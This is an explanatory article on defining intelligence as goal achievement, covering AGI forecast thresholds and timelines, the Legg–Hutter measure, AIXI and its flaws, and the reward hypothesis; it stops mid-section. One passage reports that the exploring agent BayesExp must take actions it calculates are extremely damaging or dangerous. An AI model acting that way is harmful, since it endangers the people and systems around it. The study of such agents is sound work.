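# Intelligence as goal achievement, and forecasts of when general AI will arrive

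## What is being defined and what is being forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. A chess program is narrow by comparison, because it beats every human player but can do nothing else. Researchers who study AGI try to define intelligence in a way that applies to people, animals and machines, and to forecast when machines will have it in general form.

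A forecast of when general AI will arrive needs a threshold, an event that either has or has not happened by a given year, because nobody can give a date for "intelligence" as such. One long tradition in AI holds that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. The usual thresholds follow the same idea, since nearly all of them name tasks that machines must do as well as people or better. Two forecasters who choose different tasks can name years decades apart, even if they agree on every fact about the technology.

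### Agents, environments and rewards

Researchers who define intelligence by goals use a few terms that can be illustrated with a robot vacuum cleaner. An *agent* is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in response, such as the program that steers the vacuum. The *environment* is whatever the agent acts on, such as the flat, its furniture and the dust. At each step the agent receives from the environment an observation (the bumper has touched something, the battery is at 40%) and a *reward*, a single number for how well things are going. The manufacturer might award one point per gram of dust collected and subtract fifty if the battery dies away from the charger. The *history* is the sequence of observations and actions so far, and the *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action from that history.

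The history matters because a single observation often isn't enough to identify the situation. The vacuum's bumper gives the same reading at the kitchen wall and the bedroom wall, so a policy that uses only the latest reading has to treat the two walls alike. The whole history can show which room the vacuum is in.

In this vocabulary, the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Because luck affects the total, researchers judge a policy by the total reward it collects on average. The vacuum's policy may be excellent in its own flat but useless for playing chess or driving a car. A general agent would do well in all of these environments.

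### From the Dartmouth conjecture to goals

The field took its name from *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, dated 31 August 1955. In it, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked for ten people to spend two months of the following summer studying "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that researchers could in principle describe learning, and every other feature of intelligence, exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that would use language, form abstractions, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They counted a machine as intelligent if it did things that people would call intelligent in a person.

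Half a century later, McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". The word "computational" excludes other things that help achieve goals, such as strength, money and luck. Asked for a solid definition that did not depend on human intelligence, McCarthy answered "not yet", because nobody could characterise in general which computational procedures count as intelligent. McCarthy also refused to treat intelligence as a yes-or-no property, since programs had some of its mechanisms and lacked others. Most researchers believed that human-level AI required new fundamental ideas, and McCarthy concluded that nobody could predict when it would arrive.

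Discussing IQ tests, McCarthy noted that a child's ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates well with the child's other intellectual abilities, but that even the most limited computer can do it easily. A task that is good evidence of general ability in people may therefore be no evidence of it in a machine, which is a problem for any task-based threshold for general AI.

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply the definition that McCarthy found missing. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) states their definition informally: an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can achieve its goals across many different environments. Legg and Hutter also turned this idea into a formula. The definition applies equally to people and machines. Agents can score higher or lower on it, but it doesn't fix the point at which general intelligence begins. Forecasters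 have to choose that point, and they base it on human performance.

They also tend not to require an agent. A threshold defined by tasks can be met by anything that performs them, which need not be a single system with a goal of its own. Everitt and colleagues report Eric Drexler's view that a collection of specialised AI tools could automate AI research and become superhumanly intelligent without any part of it planning towards a goal.

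### Five thresholds

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers and used two thresholds, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the AGI definition of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing group of scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and skilled forecasters. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of how AI might automate its own development, includes the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) as milestones.

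| Threshold | What machines must do | Physical work? | Limit on cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task, better than human workers and without their help | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
| FAOL | Every occupation, better than human workers and without their help | Yes | Cheaper than human workers |
| AGI (LEAP) | In every mainly non-physical occupation, beat the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks | No | At most five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
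| SAR | All AI research, as well as a human team whose every member matches the best researcher | No | 1% of the company's computing power for research judgement, 5% for coding |
| TED-AI | Virtually all cognitive tasks, at least as well as top human experts; in practice, 95% of remote jobs in the US | No | Any tenth of those jobs on half of the country's AI computing power |

SAR is the narrowest definition because it covers a single occupation. It amounts to the point at which an AI company would rather keep its automated researchers than the best human team working without AI. TED-AI covers nearly all mental work. An AI that matches top experts at virtually everything cognitive can also do AI research, at least if cost is no object, so SAR should come no later than TED-AI. The LEAP definition is less demanding. The system may leave a tenth of the tasks undone, it is compared with a strong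 professional rather than the best person alive, and it may cost five times as much as the human. But unlike TED-AI, the LEAP definition requires a system that customers can buy.

Taken literally, HLMI is the hardest of the five, because "every task" includes wiring a house. The definition excludes only those aspects of a task for which being human is inherently an advantage, such as being accepted onto a jury. A machine that outdid the best lawyers, programmers and mathematicians but could not install a socket would pass for TED-AI and fail HLMI. FAOL should be about as hard as HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Yet the researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL only by 2116. Nobody knows why, but the word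 "occupation" may bring manual work to mind where "task" does not, or respondents may have pictured employers actually replacing their staff, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption".

The definition of HLMI varies between surveys. When Müller and Bostrom polled experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), it meant a machine able to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they didn't know what a typical human is, and Müller and Bostrom later thought it might have been better to specify what they meant by "most". *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required them to do only more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median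 person paid to do them. In the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, HLMI means being better than humans at every *cognitive* task, which excludes physical work such as wiring a house. Plotting all four under one heading would make changes in wording look like changes in opinion.

Even careful readers misstate the survey's definitions. 80,000 Hours paraphrases HLMI as doing every task better *or* more cheaply, which would include a machine that was cheap but bad at the tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, a requirement the survey's wording expressly rules out.

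### Why people who agree can name different years

Suppose two engineers both expect AI to match the best experts at desk work in 2032, robots to become equally good at manual work in 2045, and most firms to have reorganised around both by 2060. If an interviewer asks one engineer about TED-AI and the other about HLMI, they will answer 2032 and 2045, and the interviewer may wrongly report that they disagree.

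The year 2060 in that story refers to a different kind of event. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists (probably inside the company that built it), when widely used products contain it, and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists mostly forecast the capability, and economists mostly forecast the effects. Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

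Forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" when forecasting HLMI, but gave no such instruction for FAOL. In its summer 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted that it had never been clear whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down, and that some of its forecasters had been assuming governments would not. Its dates are now conditional on progress being as fast as is technically feasible. Someone who expects regulation could accept every number in that model and still expect TED-AI years later than the project's dates.

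The forecasting website Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, chosen so that a judge can check them. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict in including general robotic skills and too lax in omitting long projects and new scientific insight. An AI could meet all four conditions and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

### How to read a median and a range

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated threshold, usually given as a probability distribution over years. It can be drawn as a rising curve whose height at any year is the chance that AI has reached the threshold by then. The median is the year the curve passes 50%. The 10–90% range runs from the year it passes 10% to the year it passes 90%, so the forecaster sees a 10% chance that AI reaches the threshold before the range and a 10% chance that it does so after the range or never.

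In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast when the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a project's entire coding staff, would arrive. Lifland gave a 10% chance that it would arrive by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The median is five years after the first date and more than fifty years before the last, so quoting only "2032" would leave out most of the forecast. Most AI timelines are skewed toward later dates in this way, because an event that has not happened yet cannot happen in the past but may happen at any time in the future. The median also changes with new information. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Lifland's from mid-2032 to mid-2030.

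Müller and Bostrom asked each respondent for the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance of existing, and accepted any answer up to the year 5000. The median answer was 2040, but a few very late answers pulled the mean up to 2081.

Group forecasts mix each person's own uncertainty with disagreement between people. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts first fit a smooth curve to the few points each respondent supplies and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement. Grace and colleagues averaged the curves. If one expert gives a 90% chance by 2035 and another gives 10%, the average curve passes 50% in 2035, though neither expert gives a 50% chance by that year.

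Some median forecasts are conditional. Forecasting Research Institute researchers asked LEAP's experts how likely it was that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median answers were 80% and 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. All three dates assume that the panel does reach agreement before 2100. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%, in the later 2050s. These figures are rough because they combine medians of separate answers, but a headline of "AGI by 2050" would make the panel's forecast seem several years earlier than it is.

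### AI systems in December 2026

AI systems now outperform most people at many of the tasks that forecasters use to define these thresholds. In May 2026 the evaluator METR estimated that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete software tasks that take a human expert about three hours, succeeding four times out of five. As of December, AI agents often finish jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more, and AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had sought for decades. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that models were reaching top scores within months on tests meant to stay hard for years. These abilities are uneven. The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress* (2026) describes models that beat human baselines on doctoral-level science questions, while a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. Robots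 lag well behind software, so HLMI and FAOL remain out of reach however good AI becomes at desk work. Even programming still needs people. In summer 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that AI made software engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, compared with about twenty times for a true Automated Coder.

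## The Legg–Hutter measure of intelligence

John McCarthy had no general account of which computational procedures count as intelligent. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) avoided that question by measuring only results. Their measure, Υ (upsilon), is an agent's average total reward across all the environments a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. The definition is exact enough for mathematicians to prove theorems about it, and several of those theorems have exposed serious problems with it.

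### From ten definitions to one sentence

Legg and Hutter began with ten definitions of intelligence from psychology. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, described intelligence in terms of judgement and adapting to circumstances. W. F. Dearborn described it in terms of profiting by experience, W. V. Bingham in terms of solving new problems, and Robert Sternberg in terms of achieving whatever you want in life. In all ten definitions, an individual deals with something outside itself, such as a situation or a problem. Most imply success, which makes sense only if the individual has a goal. Most also mention learning or adapting, which would be unnecessary in a world that the individual already knew completely. Legg and Hutter combined these features to define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

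That sentence mentions no particular ability. A statement signed by 52 experts lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and quick learning, and Legg and Hutter agree that an agent without these would fail in many environments. They leave these abilities out of the definition because a machine might succeed through abilities that no human has. They also leave out efficiency. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would think it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. An agent that learns from less data does score higher on their measure, but only because it starts earning rewards sooner. Some other definitions equate intelligence with efficient learning.

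### Turning the sentence into mathematics

The agent and the environment take turns, as the robot vacuum and the flat do. Legg and Hutter write the agent as π, a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history. They write the environment as μ, which gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history. The agent's inner workings don't matter, so it may be a program or a person pushing buttons.

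They illustrate this with the Two Coins Game. In each round somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses how many will show heads. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. Two fair coins show one head half the time, and no heads or two heads a quarter of the time each. Always guessing one head therefore earns 50 cents a round on average, and any other fixed guess earns 25. If the coins are biased enough, a different guess is best, and an agent can discover this only by keeping track of past rounds.

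The agent also learns its goal from reward. A goal built into the agent would limit it to one task, and a dog or most machines could not understand a goal explained in words. Legg and Hutter therefore use reward to convey the goal, as animal trainers do. The environment determines what earns reward, so the same agent can face a chess game and then a maze. This covers every possible goal only if reward can express every goal, which is disputed.

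Which of two agents has earned more total reward can depend on how long they run. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 a step, while another explores for 80 steps at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 a step. After 100 steps the quick agent has about 90 points and the explorer has 36, but after 1,000 steps they have about 900 and 936. Researchers usually handle this by discounting, which multiplies a reward i steps away by γ^i, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten steps away is worth about 0.42 now, and the agent in effect plans about 20 steps ahead. But whatever the value of γ, some tasks require planning further ahead, and Legg and Hutter wanted a single definition that didn't require anyone to choose such a parameter.

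They instead admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which makes the timing of rewards part of each environment. The Two Coins Game breaks this rule because it can pay a dollar a round forever. It would qualify if a correct guess in round k paid 1/2^k dollars. Always guessing one head would then earn an average total of 0.5 dollars, and always guessing two heads would earn 0.25.

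The range of environments should be as wide as possible, but Legg and Hutter require that a computer could calculate each environment's probabilities. Most rules that mathematics allows fail this requirement. They have no finite description, so no computer could run them as a test, and they contain little structure for an agent to learn. The requirement still allows for chance, because a program that cannot predict a coin toss can give heads a probability of one half. The actual universe seems to meet the requirement, since no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

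Infinitely many environments remain, so giving them all the same positive weight would make the weights add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 when k runs from 1 to 4, but its next value is 58. 10 is the correct answer on IQ tests because it follows from the simpler rule. Under Legg and Hutter's weighting, agents that favour simple explanations do well on average.

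The weight of an environment depends on how complicated it is, not on how hard it is to do well there. A simple environment can be hard, and a very complicated one may give the full reward whatever the agent does.

Legg and Hutter measure complexity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference machine. The reference machine is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and choosing one is much like choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a trillion random digits have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits will print them. An environment with complexity K gets a weight of 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight.

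### The formula

These pieces combine into the Legg–Hutter measure:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), added up over every μ in E

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its score. E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ. V(π, μ) is the average total reward that π collects in μ, which lies between 0 and 1. Σ adds up these rewards, each multiplied by its environment's weight. The weights add up to at most 1, so Υ also lies between 0 and 1.

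Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue, scores close to zero because it can only play chess, and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. An agent that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher, since nearly every environment has some regularity that such a table captures. Planning raises the score further. In one example, an agent on a playground slide gets a reward of 2^(−k−4) for resting at the bottom in round k, nothing for climbing, and 2^(−k) for sliding down. Climbing and then sliding takes two rounds and brings more than five times the reward of resting for two rounds. An agent that considers only its next reward keeps resting, except for occasional random moves.

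A giant table of precomputed answers could also score very highly. The philosopher Ned Block used such a table to argue that a machine could pass Turing's conversation test without real intelligence. Legg and Hutter accept that the table would count as intelligent under their measure, because they care only about how well an agent performs.

Legg and Hutter did not know how high a human would score. They thought some learning algorithms might do better than people across abstract environments, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe a test by other researchers in which people did no better than a simple learning algorithm, probably because the small environments followed random patterns that suit algorithms. A machine could therefore match the human score on Υ without being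 able to do any human job, so that score is a poor threshold for forecasts. The measure works better as a scale. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it this way, treating AGI and superintelligence as rough regions on a continuum, so that neither needs an exact boundary.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

The formula also determines what the best possible agent would do. Suppose an agent's environment is chosen at random, with each environment μ having probability 2^(−K(μ)). The agent's average reward over these random choices is Υ. The best agent therefore starts from these probabilities, updates them on the evidence, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. Hutter had described this agent, called AIXI, in 2000.

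Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a formula for AIXI's choice at step t when it looks m steps ahead. It splits into two lines, where a stands for an action and x for an observation together with its reward r:

ξ(x₁…xₙ given a₁…aₙ) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)), added up over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₙ) = x₁…xₙ

next action = argmax{aₜ} Σ{xₜ} … max{aₜ₊ₘ} Σ{xₜ₊ₘ} (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₘ) · ξ(x₁…xₜ₊ₘ given a₁…aₜ₊ₘ)

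The top line is for prediction. U is the reference machine and ℓ(q) is the length of program q in bits. The weight ξ of a sequence of observations and rewards is the sum of the weights of all programs that output exactly that sequence when given the agent's actions. This excludes any program that contradicts what has already happened.

The bottom line of the formula describes planning and is easiest to read from right to left. We multiply the total reward of each possible future by that future's weight. For the last step, we add these products over everything the environment might send back (Σ) and keep the action with the highest sum (max). We repeat this for each earlier step until we reach the present, where we choose the action with the highest total (argmax).

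Suppose only two environments were possible, the Two Coins Game with fair coins, with a complexity of 3 bits, and the same game with two-headed coins, with a complexity of 6 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/64, a ratio of eight to one. AIXI starts by guessing one head, which wins with probability 0.44, against 0.33 for guessing two. Then two heads come up. This happens a quarter of the time with fair coins and every time with two-headed coins, so the ratio falls to two to one. AIXI switches to guessing two heads, which now wins half the time, against a third of the time for guessing one.

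AIXI's predictions become accurate quickly. Veness and colleagues, adapting a proof from Hutter, show that if μ is the true environment, the squared errors of these predictions total at most K(μ) × 0.69 on average over AIXI's whole run. For an environment of 100 bits, the average total is at most 69, however long AIXI runs. But the bound covers only predictions about the actions that AIXI takes.

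### How the reference machine changes the ranking

For example, three environments, A, B and C, might have complexities of 3, 5 and 8 bits. A specialist collects the full reward in A and nothing in the other two. A generalist collects 0.6 of the reward in A, 0.7 in B and 0.8 in C. Another reference machine might have built-in instructions that give B a shorter description than A, swapping their complexities.

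| | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 0.125 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Environment B | 0.031 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Environment C | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Score on machine 1 | | | 0.125 | 0.100 |
| Score on machine 2 | | | 0.031 | 0.109 |

The agents and environments are the same on both machines, but their ranking changes. The specialist scores higher on machine 1, although it is helpless in two of the three environments, while the generalist scores more than three times as high as the specialist on machine 2.

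Legg and Hutter knew that changing the machine could change how agents rank. They took some comfort from the invariance theorem, which limits how much measured complexity can differ between two machines. The difference can be no larger than the length of an interpreter, a program that makes one machine simulate the other. A difference of 100 bits hardly matters when we measure the complexity of a long book. In Υ, however, complexity is an exponent, so a difference of 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

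A badly chosen machine adds only a limited number of mistakes to sequence prediction, because the predictor sees the right answer after every guess and the evidence eventually outweighs any initial bias. An agent, however, sees only the results of the actions it takes. If its starting weights make an action look disastrous, it may never try the action and never find out that the weights were wrong.

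Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, turned this into a proof that no invariance theorem for AIXI can exist. They take any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and construct an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of environments as long as the agent follows the policy. Once the agent deviates, its reward is zero forever, which they call hell. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight. They call the resulting weights a dogmatic prior, where a prior is the set of probabilities an agent starts with.

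An agent that follows the policy sees the same things whether or not hell exists, so it never gets any evidence against hell. If the threat starts with 99% of the weight, it keeps that 99%, and AIXI expects deviating to be worth at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if deviating would in fact bring the maximum reward. AIXI will stick to the policy as long as it expects the policy to earn more than that. If the policy predicts every third bit of a sequence correctly and gets the rest wrong, AIXI will be right a third of the time, which is worse than guessing at random.

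These results undermine the measure as well as the agent. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score as close as we like to the lowest possible value of Υ on the original machine. Any computable policy, including "do nothing", scores almost as high as possible on some machine. For agents with a fixed lifespan, Leike and Hutter also found machines on which every policy gets the same score, because these machines scramble the agent's actions in every possible way and give each way the same weight.

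Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal, which undercuts another argument for calling AIXI the best agent. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This definition does not use the weights, and Hutter had already proved that AIXI satisfies it. To see why every policy does, suppose a rival does better than the original policy in some environment. The rival must then act differently from the original policy after some history. A computable environment can reproduce that history, then give a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well in every environment.

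Therefore, unless two agents earn exactly the same reward in every environment, their ranking depends on the machine. Each agent does better than the other in some environment, and it ranks higher on a machine that gives that environment enough weight.

### Natural machines and relative standards

The machines in these proofs are contrived, and allowing only natural machines would exclude them. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) had already shown that the measure is biased without some such restriction. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to favour machines that other machines can imitate with short programs, but found that no stable set of weights would express this preference.

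Another proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can imitate each other with short programs. Someone would still have to choose the standard machine, and the test might not exclude dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the dogmatic machine in the example above needs only about seven extra bits to run programs written for the original machine. The original machine can also imitate the dogmatic one with a short program if the policy is as simple as "do nothing".

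Legg and Veness suggest that a complicated reference machine should resemble the real world, with three-dimensional space and elementary physics, so that likely environments are ones an agent might meet. The C-test, an older relative of the Legg–Hutter measure, asks for the next item in sequences such as a, d, g, j. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) approaches this test with a large language model as the reference machine, one that always gives the same output for the same input. "Simple" would then presumably mean something like "easy to describe to a system trained on a great deal of human writing". That is a natural standard for people, but Legg and Hutter wanted one that favoured no culture or species.

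Some critics reject the weighting itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but finds no good reason to use Occam's razor. Even a perfectly natural reference machine would not resolve this objection, because it would still give simple environments more weight.

Another reply is to accept that the standard is relative. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, but that it may still serve as a gold standard once someone has chosen a universal machine. This departs from normal practice in algorithmic information theory, where, according to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine. The results about prediction hold for every machine, but a ranking of agents by Υ does not. The relative reading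 still seems the most defensible. On this reading, a score on Υ shows how well an agent does given a stated view of which worlds are simple.

Researchers can also change the agent. AIXI keeps its early biases because it explores too little, and Tor Lattimore designed a variant called BayesExp that explores more. On any reference machine, BayesExp's average performance approaches the best available from wherever it has ended up. Leike and Hutter doubt that this is the right goal. BayesExp has to take actions that it calculates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It also meets the goal if it falls into an inescapable trap, as long as it then performs as well as possible there.

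### What researchers can compute

Even with the reference machine fixed, nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that produces it, so to know it we must rule out every shorter program. Some of those programs will still be running when we check, and no general method can tell which of them will ever finish. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) avoids the problem by replacing all computable environments with a finite list of tasks, weighted by difficulty. The score is then computable, but someone has to choose the tasks and weights.

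Legg and Veness kept the original weighting without calculating any complexities. They generated programs at random, bit by bit, ran each one as an environment and averaged the agent's reward. A particular 20-bit program is half as likely to be generated as a particular 19-bit program, so shorter programs automatically count for more. For their reference machine, they used BF, a programming language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for randomness. They discarded programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a single turn. They also ran each program a second time with its rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

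The agents ranked in the expected order when each had 100,000 steps to learn an environment. An agent that only tracked the average reward of each action beat random behaviour, three versions of Q-learning (a standard learning method) did better, and an approximation of AIXI called MC-AIXI scored highest. But MC-AIXI learned slowly and ranked lower in shorter trials. The ranking hardly changed when Legg and Veness altered the machine, for example by using 2, 10 or 20 symbols on its tape instead of 5. They found it encouraging that the first and only language they tried gave sensible results. But the altered machines were all small variations on that language, so the experiment can't show that two quite different natural machines would produce similar rankings.

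Veness and colleagues had developed MC-AIXI. Exact planning is infeasible even when the agent already knows its environment. With four possible actions and 16 possible responses at each step, there are 64^10, or about a billion billion, possible futures ten steps ahead. MC-AIXI samples some of these futures, mostly the promising ones. For prediction, it replaces the set of all programs with a smaller family of models that predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits, and it gives simpler models more weight.

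The researchers tested MC-AIXI on nine small games without giving it the rules. In one game, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a pot of gold. Finding the gold earns 10 points, meeting the tiger loses 100, and listening loses 1 but gives the tiger's position correctly 85% of the time. If an agent listens once, opening the door it thinks is safe loses 6.5 points on average. If it listens twice and hears the same thing both times, opening that door gains about 6.7. A good agent therefore has to give up points for information before it opens a door, and MC-AIXI learned to do so.

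With enough experience and search, MC-AIXI approached the best possible play in eight of the games, though a three-card version of poker took five million steps. The ninth was a version of Pacman in which the agent could see only the walls next to it and had limited clues about food and ghosts. MC-AIXI learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it did not learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Veness and colleagues said it could not handle real images or sound because its models use too few of the preceding bits.

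No computer can run AIXI exactly, and *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) gives this as a reason to keep looking for practical approximations. Theorists have also looked for other ideal agents to approximate. AIXI and all earlier agents with comparable proofs build a model of the environment and use it to choose actions. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) introduces AIQI, which instead directly predicts the total reward that will follow. It is the first model-free agent proven to eventually perform within a small margin of the best possible in general environments. The proof assumes that the truth is among the hypotheses AIQI starts with, a condition called a grain of truth.

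### An agent outside its world

AIXI has another flaw, which unlimited computing power would not remove. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside. Nothing in the game can alter the player's brain, but a real agent runs on a computer that is part of the world it acts on. If a robot vacuum ran AIXI, it would plan as if it would keep choosing actions correctly even after water reached its circuits or someone replaced its program.

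AIXI's list of possible worlds cannot include a world that contains AIXI or another agent like it. Every world on the list is computable, at least approximately, and AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. If two AIXIs met, neither would have a correct hypothesis about the other.

Wyeth and Hutter analysed the most direct repair, which is to treat the agent's actions as more data for the same programs to predict. They proved that this version, "joint AIXI", can fail in a very simple environment that returns each action as the reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on predicting that the reward will match the action. Rescaling its probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn any deterministic environment. The proof of failure assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would choose such a sequence itself.

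They think more highly of a version that uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that use the oracle themselves. A program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite, so the oracle answers such queries at random. With this oracle, AIXI-like agents are no harder to compute than the worlds on their lists, and those worlds can contain other agents like them. Earlier work had shown that a program can approximate such an oracle by making guesses that eventually settle on the right answers, although nobody can tell when they have settled. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends that result from strings of ones and zeros to larger alphabets.

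Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles to design agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each of an agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. This changes how the agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. In this game each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own will defect, but an embedded agent calculates that the copy will almost certainly do whatever it does, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues did not have to add this reasoning by hand, because the agent's preference for simplicity already makes similar agents more likely. A universe with two copies of one program takes fewer bits to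 describe than a universe with two different programs.

All of these agents still have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this the serious limitation of reflective AIXI. They also do not know how reflective AIXI would treat an AI that improves itself. An agent that can consider every program has little to gain from rewriting its own code to run faster.

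## Which goals can be written as a reward

The Legg–Hutter measure gives every agent its goal as a reward, so it can test agents only on goals that a reward can express. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (the study of agents that learn from reward), proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives as reward.

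Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain why the reward hypothesis matters. If intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as McCarthy held, and every goal can be written as a reward, then solving reinforcement learning would solve AI. (The later reward-is-enough hypothesis is a separate claim about where intelligent abilities come from.) If the reward hypothesis is false, an agent could be very good at achieving some goals without this raising its score on the Legg–Hutter measure.

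Bowling and colleagues neither confirmed nor refuted the hypothesis. They worked out the exact conditions that a goal must meet.

### Goals as rankings of histories

A goal here is a ranking of histories. The owner of a robot vacuum might rank a history that ends with a clean floor above one that ends with a flat battery under the sofa. Because luck affects what happens, the ranking also covers gambles, such as a 90% chance of the clean floor and a 10% chance of the flat battery. The ranking doesn't depend on the environment, which only limits the gambles that the agent can bring about.

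A ranking of gambles also ranks policies, since each policy produces a gamble over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if its gamble ranks at least as high at every step from some point onwards. Bowling and colleagues compare total rewards in the same way. On their reading, the reward hypothesis is true if, for every such ranking, some reward puts policies in the same order.

They look for a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest observation and action. Nearly all reinforcement learning uses rewards of this kind.

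### Four axioms that give a utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the first four conditions in the 1940s as axioms of rational choice. A simple example set in a café can illustrate them.

*Completeness* requires that every pair of options can be compared, so a customer must prefer tea to coffee, prefer coffee to tea, or like them equally. *Transitivity* requires that a customer who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice, which rules out cycles.

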